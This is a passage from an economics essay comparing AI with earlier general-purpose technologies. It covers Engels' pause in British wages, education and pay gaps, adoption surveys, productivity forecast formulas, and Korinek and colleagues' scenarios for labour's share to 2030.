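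In this model, everyone's wages grow as fast as the technology improves in the long run, so workers who can't switch lose only relative to others. The model therefore can't explain a long period in which output rose but average pay barely grew.

### Engels' pause

Real wages in Britain seem to have lagged behind output per worker for part of the Industrial Revolution. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reported that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor.

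Allen estimates that labour's share of British national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20 per cent to over 40 per cent. This happened, he argues, because new technology made workers more productive only if they had more capital to work with, and Britain did not yet have enough.

A made-up economy shows how this works. Let $K$ be the capital stock and $AL$ the number of workers multiplied by how effective each one is, both starting at 1. Output is

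$$Y = \frac{100}{0.4/K + 0.6/(AL)}$$

In this formula, capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other, the number of workers is fixed, and each unit of capital or labour earns what one more unit would produce.

| | Output | Wages | Profits | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Workers 50% more effective, same capital | 125 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 50% |
| Capital also 50% higher | 150 | 90 | 60 | 60% |

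When workers become more effective, output rises by a quarter but wages rise by only 4 per cent, because capital is now scarce and its owners can earn more from it. Wages catch up once there is enough capital. In Allen's model, owners save a fixed share of their income, so their higher profits funded the capital that eventually ended the pause in wage growth.

Allen also ran his model without population growth, and the pause disappeared, because Britain no longer had to equip a rapidly growing workforce. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were keeping up with output, so population growth can't be the whole explanation. Other historians blame wars, bad harvests and import restrictions for making food expensive. Allen considers these secondary because his model reproduces both the pause and the recovery without them.

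### Bread, cotton and the wage figures

The size of the pause depends heavily on the figures used. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that Allen's method should have given a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, not 46. The 12 per cent figure for wages comes from an older index, and Allen's own index gives 18 per cent. Other estimates of real wage growth over the same 60 years are much higher, at 46.5 per cent (Gregory Clark) and 35 per cent (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf).

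Allen replies that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that even Clark's series shows a pause. Crafts doesn't prefer the higher estimates either. He kept Allen's wage data and combined them with newer figures for output and prices:

| 1770 = 100 | Output per worker | Wages relative to the cost of living | Wages relative to the price of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
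| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

The last two columns use the same money wages and differ only in the prices. If a mill doubles its output of cloth and the price halves, its revenue doesn't change. Its wage bill doesn't change either, so labour's share stays the same. Measured in cloth, wages have doubled. But workers who spend most of their money on bread and rent are hardly better off, and much of the gain goes to whoever buys the cloth. Cotton cloth was exported and its price was falling rapidly, so part of the gain went to buyers abroad.

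Calculating labour's share requires comparing wages with the price of what workers produce. Crafts did this and found that the share barely changed, from 61 per cent in 1770 to 60 per cent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent of national income while land rents fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent, so on these figures industrialists gained mainly relative to landowners.

*Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for a general-purpose technology badly harming workers' living standards. Steam added almost nothing to productivity before 1830, so it can hardly have caused the pause in wage growth, which was well under way by then. The industries most people associate with the Industrial Revolution (textiles, metals and machine-making) employed only 13 per cent of workers even in 1851. Crafts thinks wages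 grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The population was also growing so fast that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820 if they had followed the pattern of earlier centuries.

His argument about steam is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a role for the cotton machines, which were less general and arrived earlier. His figures also show living standards lagging well behind output. Between 1790 and 1830, output per worker rose by almost 20 per cent, while what workers could buy with their pay rose by less than 5 per cent. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who received the difference.

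### Pay gaps in the age of electricity and the age of computers

In the United States, pay gaps narrowed as electricity spread and widened as computers spread. *The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007) found that the extra pay for educated and skilled work was exceptionally high around 1900, fell in several stages over the next eight decades, and rose sharply from the early 1980s. By 2005, the extra pay for a college degree was back at its 1915 level.

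Their main explanation is that technology steadily raised the demand for educated workers in both periods, while the supply grew at different speeds. In a simple version,

$$g_{\text{premium}} = \frac{g_{\text{demand}} - g_{\text{supply}}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 2 and relative demand for graduates grows by 4 per cent a year. If their relative supply grows by 5 per cent, the premium falls by about 12 per cent over 25 years. If supply grows by only 2 per cent, the premium rises by about 28 per cent, although demand grew at the same rate in both cases.

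Schooling expanded very quickly in the electrical era. Few young Americans finished high school at the start of the century, but by 1940 the typical one did. The fall in inequality after electrification therefore does not show that electricity inherently helps less educated workers more than computing does. The timing also weakens that inference, because Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, find particularly large declines in inequality in the 1940s, two decades after factory electrification had its main effect on productivity.

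Autor and colleagues attribute 75 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 to larger pay gaps between education levels, but only 38 per cent of the rise from 2000 to 2017. Their framework also implies that demand for college graduates has been growing more slowly, which would be surprising if computers simply raised demand for educated workers.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish between automation, which takes tasks away from workers (displacement), and other inventions, which create tasks that people do better than machines (reinstatement). In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) uses this distinction to summarise the last two centuries. New tasks for engineers, telephone operators and machine technicians helped raise wages from the later nineteenth century onward, whereas many recent computer systems have automated work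 without creating enough new tasks.

The task explanation can account for workers becoming worse off in absolute terms, which is harder to explain if technology only makes some people more productive. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and the United States have been flat since the 1970s, as they were from 1770 to 1840, while output per worker grew in both periods. The explanation is harder to test for the distant past, though, because historians have much better records of wages and schooling than of the tasks people did.

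### Do gains spread without bargaining power?

Many economists expect the gains from technology to reach workers without much help. Competition lowers prices, customers spend the savings on other things, and the firms that make those things hire more people. British experience partly supports this. According to Crafts, the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, while the share of working-class families stayed at about 61 per cent.

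Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that whether workers share the gains is a choice, because it depends on which technologies people develop and whether workers have the power to demand a share. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024) returns to the early cotton industry. The economist David Ricardo at first believed machinery would help workers but later changed his mind. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet the real wages of its weavers did not rise for decades. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't push for their share.

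The two views overlap, because new jobs elsewhere give workers bargaining power even without a union. Suppose a machine doubles what its operator produces, from 100 to 200 a week, and almost anyone can learn to run it. If displaced workers can earn only 40 elsewhere, the owner can hire an operator for little more than 40. If other industries are offering 80, the owner has to pay about 80. A union can then raise pay above what workers could earn elsewhere.

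Allen's model is some evidence that workers don't always need bargaining power to share the gains. It reproduces the rise in British wages after 1840 even though workers in the model earn only what they add to output. But Allen set the model's key parameters using the income shares of 1770 to 1860, so it was bound to fit that period reasonably well. It fits the shares less closely after 1860, so unions, politics and other influences may also have affected them.

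Europe adopted computers too. *The Effects of Technical Change on Labor Market Inequalities* (Hornstein, Krusell and Violante, 2004) reports that wage inequality did not rise there as it did in the United States, but unemployment increased sharply. A plausible reason is that European unions and wage rules protected the pay of people who kept their jobs. If so, bargaining power affects how workers share the losses from a new technology as well as how much of the gain they get.

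### Inventions that replace people and inventions that enhance their work

In *AI as the next GPT*, Trajtenberg (2017) distinguishes human-enhancing inventions, which extend what people can do, as a surgical robot does for a surgeon, from human-replacing inventions, which do the work instead. Human-replacing inventions often leave people only simple jobs whose wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. His example is Walmart, where advanced logistics left many employees with badly paid, routine work. He would like governments to encourage human-enhancing inventions but admits it is hard to say whether they can.

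The same invention can enhance one person's work and replace another's. Spinning machines replaced people who spun at home, but they gave handloom weavers plenty of cheap yarn. Crafts reports that a weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and the number of weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. The power loom then replaced them, and their pay was back at 75 pence by 1830 and their number down to 43,000 by 1850. Nobody in 1790 could have classified cotton machinery as good or bad for weavers without knowing what inventors would do next.

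A general-purpose technology is even harder to classify because it has so many uses. Computer chips went into machines that helped engineers design products and into machines that did clerks' work. Any attempt to influence the direction of invention would therefore have to focus on the application sectors, where people decide how to use the technology.

Governments can also change the jobs themselves. Trajtenberg gives the example of American nurses, who in 1946 earned about a third as much as women in the garment industry. A 1964 law helped turn nursing into a profession with academic training. Pay and status rose, and nurses took on more responsibility and used more advanced equipment. Limits on who could become a nurse may also have raised pay, at patients' expense, so the example doesn't prove that training alone made nurses more productive.

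Such reforms mostly help people who are entering an occupation. Trajtenberg writes that the losers from a new general-purpose technology tend to be middle-aged, to have less education than average and to live in places with few other kinds of work. He thinks they typically stay behind even where the welfare state reduces their losses. Someone who loses a job for good at 50 may live another 25 or 30 years, and average wages can recover completely in that time if younger people take the new jobs.

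## Is artificial intelligence following the same path?

So far, artificial intelligence is following the same path in most respects. It has spread quickly, keeps improving and has begun to prompt other inventions. Its effect on national productivity is still small, as the effects of steam, electricity and computers were in their early years. Forecasts of its future effect differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will take on and how soon.

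### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, computer code or images on request. Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI most resembles the light bulb, the electric dynamo or the compound microscope. In their account, the light bulb raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated.

The dynamo is their example of a general-purpose technology. Each invention that used electricity, such as the light bulb, temporarily raised growth, and these effects overlapped. Suppose a light bulb raises output per hour by 2 per cent over the ten years it takes to spread. Annual growth is then 0.2 percentage points higher for that decade and returns to normal afterwards. If people instead come up with another invention of that size every five years, two are soon spreading at any one time, and growth stays 0.4 points higher as long as the inventions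 continue.

The microscope, like hybrid corn, was a method of invention because it made research more productive. Baily and colleagues expect such methods to have a lasting effect on growth. They conclude that generative AI has characteristics of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a method of invention, like the microscope. In 2025, however, they had only "green shoots" of quantitative evidence that it would raise productivity.

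### Many users, little use

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology. But they also find that most American firms use it lightly or not at all.

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The Census Bureau's regular business survey puts the share at about 20 per cent, while other surveys put it at 58 to 78 per cent, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Federal Reserve paper. Part of the gap comes from how the question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's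 *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

Part of it also comes from counting a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure from 18 to 32 per cent, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic.

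Surveys agree much more closely on how intensively people use AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the United States, the share of workers using generative AI in their jobs rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 41 per cent in November 2025, but only about 10 per cent use AI at work every day.

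Adoption is still rising fast. In the New York region, over 60 per cent of service firms and about half of manufacturers now use AI, up from 40 and 26 per cent a year earlier, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). But within those firms, a small share of workers tends to account for most of the use.

Starting from a measure of which tasks people already use Anthropic's model Claude for, Korinek and colleagues estimate the share of all work that AI affects in mid-2026 at 14 per cent. They assume that people use AI for those tasks about one time in ten, so AI plays a part in only about 1.4 per cent of paid work. The estimate is rough, and the 14 per cent is deliberately cautious, since it counts assistance at half weight and ignores tasks for which few people use Claude. Even if the true figure were three times as high, AI would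 play no part in more than 95 per cent of work.

### How fast is it getting cheaper?

AI meets the criterion of continued improvement more clearly than any of the earlier technologies did. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models about three times more efficient each year, and note that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks.

Computer prices took roughly three decades to fall by a factor of 10,000 relative to other consumer prices. If the cost of running a model fell threefold every year, the same fall would take less than nine years, and cheaper hardware would shorten the time further.

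Falling costs make new uses of AI worthwhile, as they did for integrated circuits. Suppose an insurer wants AI to read a million old claims. At 30 cents each, the job costs \$300,000. If the cost falls by two-thirds every year, the job will cost about \$1,200 five years later. Many such jobs would not be worth doing at the higher price. But the insurer must also pay people to check doubtful answers and connect the model to its records, and those costs fall much more slowly. As the price of AI approaches zero, these other costs largely determine how much a firm gains from using it.

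### Are other inventions following?

Patents arrive too late to show much about generative AI, so economists have looked at hiring. In *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) used online job postings to compare emerging technologies and found that machine learning and related data-science techniques were relatively likely to be general-purpose. Unlike patent data, job postings include firms that use a technology without patenting anything, such as a bank that hires someone to build a fraud detector. But a posting shows only that a firm wants to use the technology, not that it goes on to invent anything. The study also mostly concerns the kinds of AI that came before ChatGPT.

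Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track how AI specialists moved among some 16,000 American companies, much as Tambe and Hitt had done for information technology workers. Firms became more productive when they hired AI specialists from companies that had invested heavily in AI. For a given amount of labour, these spillovers were two to three times as large as those from traditional information technology.

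The specialists brought large gains if they came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of constant experimentation, but little otherwise. Wang and colleagues suggest that these specialists had learned how to fit a model to a particular business, which can't be learned from a manual. Good firms may simply hire from other good firms, so the researchers also used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which restrict workers from joining a rival, and the results held up.

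These findings suggest that co-invention matters at least as much for AI as it did for computers, and that the know-how behind it is harder to copy. They may apply less to generative AI, which an accountant or a nurse can use without hiring a specialist.

In ordinary firms, the gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs, according to a survey of American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). If this is right, firms are using AI to make new or better things, as one would expect of a general-purpose technology. However, the evidence is only what executives report, and they also reported larger productivity gains than their own figures showed.

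The best evidence that AI works like a microscope comes from mathematics and biology. Carollo and colleagues point to the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and to AlphaFold, which biologists use to study proteins. They think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development more generally.

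Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a researcher needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the proof. But a new drug still needs years of trials. Companies have so far used relatively little AI in research and development, according to 金融界, so most of the economy's research has yet to change much.

Like the patent studies, this evidence does not test innovational complementarity directly. Spending on AI has clearly coincided with faster invention in chips and in software built around AI models, but nobody has measured how much each side raises the return to the other.

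### What the productivity figures show

In controlled trials, AI often makes people much more productive. Baily and colleagues list several, including one in which call-centre workers became 14 per cent more productive and another in which programmers finished a task 56 per cent faster. But they also cite a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which about 80 per cent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their profits. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

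National figures agree more closely with the surveys than with the trials. American labour productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the dozen years before. But Carollo and colleagues find that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on it appears small so far. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so the finding doesn't cover the most recent models.

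So far, AI has visibly added to GDP through investment, above all in data centres. 金融界 reports that plans for new data centres totalled more than \$1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly \$300 billion in 2024, and that spending is expected to exceed 2 per cent of GDP a year by the end of 2027.

This spending adds less to GDP than the amount spent, because about half of it goes on imports, mainly computing equipment, which don't count towards American output. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one later finds a good use for it.

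Productivity may fall before it rises in firms that reorganise around AI, as it did in the American factories that McElheran and colleagues studied. AI also still does very little of the work, which is an even simpler reason to expect only small gains so far.

### One formula, very different forecasts

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity:

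$$\text{gain} \approx m \times d \times a \times s_L$$

Here $m$ is the share of tasks that AI could affect, $d$ is the share of those tasks in which it pays to use AI, $a$ is the saving in labour costs where firms use it, and $s_L$ is labour's share of the value produced. The reasoning is that halving the cost of something that makes up 2 per cent of the economy saves the economy 1 per cent.

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 use a version of the formula too, although their full model adds a good deal to it. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the inputs side by side:

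| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect ($m$) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work using AI ($d$) | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving where firms use AI ($a$) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share ($s_L$) | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
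| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

In the scenarios, $a$ is a logarithm, and values of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 mean that costs fall by 26, 36 and 55 per cent.

Aghion and Bunel's estimated gain is ten times Acemoglu's, though no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Acemoglu's estimate rises as his inputs are replaced with theirs one at a time. If AI could affect 60 per cent of tasks instead of 20, it would rise from 0.66 to 2.0 per cent. Assuming that AI is profitable to use in half of those tasks raises it to 4.3 per cent, and using their larger cost saving raises it to 6.4. Different figures for labour's share account for the rest. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many tasks AI will reach, and much less about how much money it saves on each.

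Acemoglu's 23 per cent now looks too low. It comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how often automating visual tasks would be profitable. Running a model has since become far cheaper, so AI should be profitable for a larger share of the tasks it can do. Better models have also widened the range of those tasks. But neither trend shows that firms will reach Aghion and Bunel's 50 per cent within ten years.

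Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4.6 per cent for Acemoglu and 30 per cent for Aghion and Bunel. The extreme scenario also assumes 30 per cent, but over six years instead of ten and with larger savings. A forecast that sounds extreme can therefore combine a fairly familiar assumption about how far AI will eventually spread with a much less familiar one about how fast.

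The formula also explains why AI's effect is hard to see in national statistics. With AI involved in 1.4 per cent of work in mid-2026, and a saving of 0.30 to 0.45, the total gain is between 0.25 and 0.4 per cent. Spread over about two years, that is too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same mid-2026 reading, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Small effects today are therefore equally consistent with modest and extreme outcomes later.

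People's expectations don't settle the matter either. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over three years, which is close to the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers put GDP near the substantial scenario. But about 30 per cent of them expected AI to save no time on a task that suits it, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time.

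### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts what people save when AI helps with work they already do. It leaves out the new products, processes and ways of organising work that AI might make possible, which are the specific inventions central to the theory of general-purpose technologies.

An economist in 1900 could have used the same method to forecast the effect of electric motors. If, to use invented figures, power made up 5 per cent of a factory's costs and motors cut the cost of power by a fifth, the forecast gain would have been 1 per cent. Because the method starts from a list of existing tasks, the forecast would have missed the redesigned factories of the 1920s, which contributed much more than cheaper power did.

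The formula also leaves out the cost of retraining and redesign, so it could overstate the gain in the first few years while understating it later. Any number an economist added for inventions that don't exist yet would be close to a guess.

The Anthropic Institute scenarios also leave out much of this. They allow AI to create new tasks for people, but those tasks only move income back to workers and don't themselves add to output. AI speeds up research only slightly in the model, because the share of GDP spent on research rises at the same slow pace with or without AI. AI therefore helps research only by enlarging the economy and, with it, the research budget. If GDP is 5 per cent higher, the part of productivity growth that comes from new ideas rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 per cent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would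 be without AI.

Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound. In their model, research can't improve AI itself. They set the path of AI's abilities in advance, so each scenario's assumptions already include any speedup in AI research.

A larger effect on research would still raise growth only temporarily if good ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate under which a permanent 1 per cent increase in research raises the stock of ideas by only about 0.35 per cent in the long run. On these figures, if AI doubled the effective amount of research overnight, growth in the stock of ideas would jump from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent a year. It would fall to 2.4 per cent after ten years and almost to its original rate after 50. The stock of ideas would approach a level 27 per cent higher than without the boost from AI.

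A tool that improves research once, like the microscope, therefore raises growth only temporarily, as the light bulb did, but over a much longer period. This is contrary to Baily and colleagues' expectation of a sustained increase in growth. Growth stays higher only if research keeps expanding faster than before, which might happen with an AI that improves every year. If AI made effective research grow by an extra 10 per cent a year, ideas would eventually grow 3.5 percentage points faster. But this assumes that AI can do all of the research, and in many fields people still have to run the experiments.

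### What happens to labour's share?

The scenarios differ more in who receives the income than in any other respect except growth itself. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive jobs (managers, professionals, sales and office staff), who make up 62 per cent of the workforce, and everyone else. AI affects only the cognitive jobs, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The figures for 2030 are as follows, with GDP and wages compared with an economy without AI:

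| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by much more than total factor productivity because firms also invest more. In the substantial scenario, firms end up with almost 14 per cent more capital, which adds about five percentage points to the rise in GDP, on top of three from higher productivity.

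Labour's share falls because automation moves a task's whole wage bill from workers to the owners of capital, even if it saves little. If an AI system does a \$100 job for \$95, society saves \$5 but workers lose \$100 of pay. The size of this effect depends on how much AI use replaces people instead of assisting them, and on how many new tasks appear for people. The fraction that replaces people is a half in the modest scenario, three-quarters in the substantial scenario and nine-tenths in the extreme scenario. The modest scenario has one new task for every two that AI takes over, the substantial scenario has one for every four, and the extreme scenario has none. None of these numbers is a forecast for 2030.

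In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive practically all of the extra output. The reason resembles Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which wages lagged because capital was scarce. If the economy could add data centres and other capital without limit at the old rate of return, wages in the substantial scenario would be about 5.5 per cent higher than without AI, instead of about 2 per cent. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows faster than ordinary saving would allow over five years, because investors around the world pay for computing equipment and can install it within a year or two. If capital grows more slowly than they assume, wages could be considerably lower.

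So far, changes in the labour market have been small and have mostly affected young people. One study that Carollo and colleagues discuss found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. Most of the drop came from less hiring rather than layoffs. These workers make up too little of the workforce to have changed labour's share of national income much.

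Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people see its products, though its institute publishes every assumption behind its scenarios and assigns them no probabilities. The accompanying comparisons deserve some caution. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet. Computing as a whole added 1.79 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1996–2001, while AI in the modest scenario adds less than 0.3 points a year. The internet was only part of computing, and the two figures measure slightly different things, but if AI matched the computer boom, the result would look more like the substantial scenario than the modest one.

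### Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

The main reason to expect a long delay is that firms still have to change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects more than its capabilities will. Some economists take a similar view, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Adoption surveys support this view. Two in five American workers had tried generative AI at work within three years of ChatGPT's release, so access was clearly not the main obstacle, yet few used it daily.

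Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's results in mathematics are a poor guide to how soon it can run a marketing department. If AI speeds up half of a firm's work, the other half will limit the firm's gains, as with faster computers.

Physical constraints add to the delay. Data centres need land, electricity and water, and some local governments have restricted them. 金融界 reports that waiting times for some gas turbines, which generate power for data centres, have risen from two years to more than five.

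AI could raise productivity faster than electricity did, partly because firms already own much of the equipment they need. An American manufacturer in 1900 needed power lines, motors and eventually a new building to get the full benefit of electricity. A firm today can start using AI over its existing internet connection, on computers its employees already have, and many of its records are already digital. This explains why AI reached so many users so quickly, but it is less useful for predicting how long firms will take to reorganise.

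AI might shorten the reorganisation too, because it can do some of the work. When large organisations moved off mainframes in the 1990s, much of the cost came from rewriting complicated programs, and AI is now good at writing programs. The bank in the earlier example would save \$2 million a year by switching to a new system at a cost of \$12 million. When the cost fell by a quarter each year, the bank waited two years and paid \$6.75 million. If AI tools made the cost fall by half each year, the bank would still wait two years, because waiting would save it even more, but it would pay only \$3 million. If the cost fell by 90 per cent a year, it would switch after one year and pay \$1.2 million.

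Rapid improvement therefore makes reorganisation cheaper, but it also gives firms a reason to wait until the tools are better. Some of the light use in the surveys may come from firms that are sensibly waiting. If so, adoption could deepen quite suddenly once the improvement slows or the savings become too large to postpone.

The tools help less with the parts of reorganisation that depend on agreement between people. A model can rewrite a hospital's software, but people still have to settle whether doctors or administrators have the final say on a test, and who is liable if the model's prediction is wrong. Nobody has yet measured how much of the cost of co-invention comes from software and how much from such disputes. The split probably varies a great deal between, say, a software company and a hospital.

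The largest possible acceleration would come from AI that does research, including research on AI. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do essentially all work. Fully automating production alone would raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share of income, because machines could build more machines without more workers. Automating research as well would let machines improve themselves. No earlier general-purpose technology could do this; electricity helped engineers make better electrical equipment, but people had to do the inventing.

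AI coding tools already speed up AI research, so part of this feedback exists. Whether it leads to much faster growth depends on how much time the remaining tasks take. Suppose a research project takes ten months of thinking and programming and two months of experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, projects would finish six times as fast. If the experiments took six months instead of two, projects would finish less than three times as fast, and only faster experiments would shorten them further.
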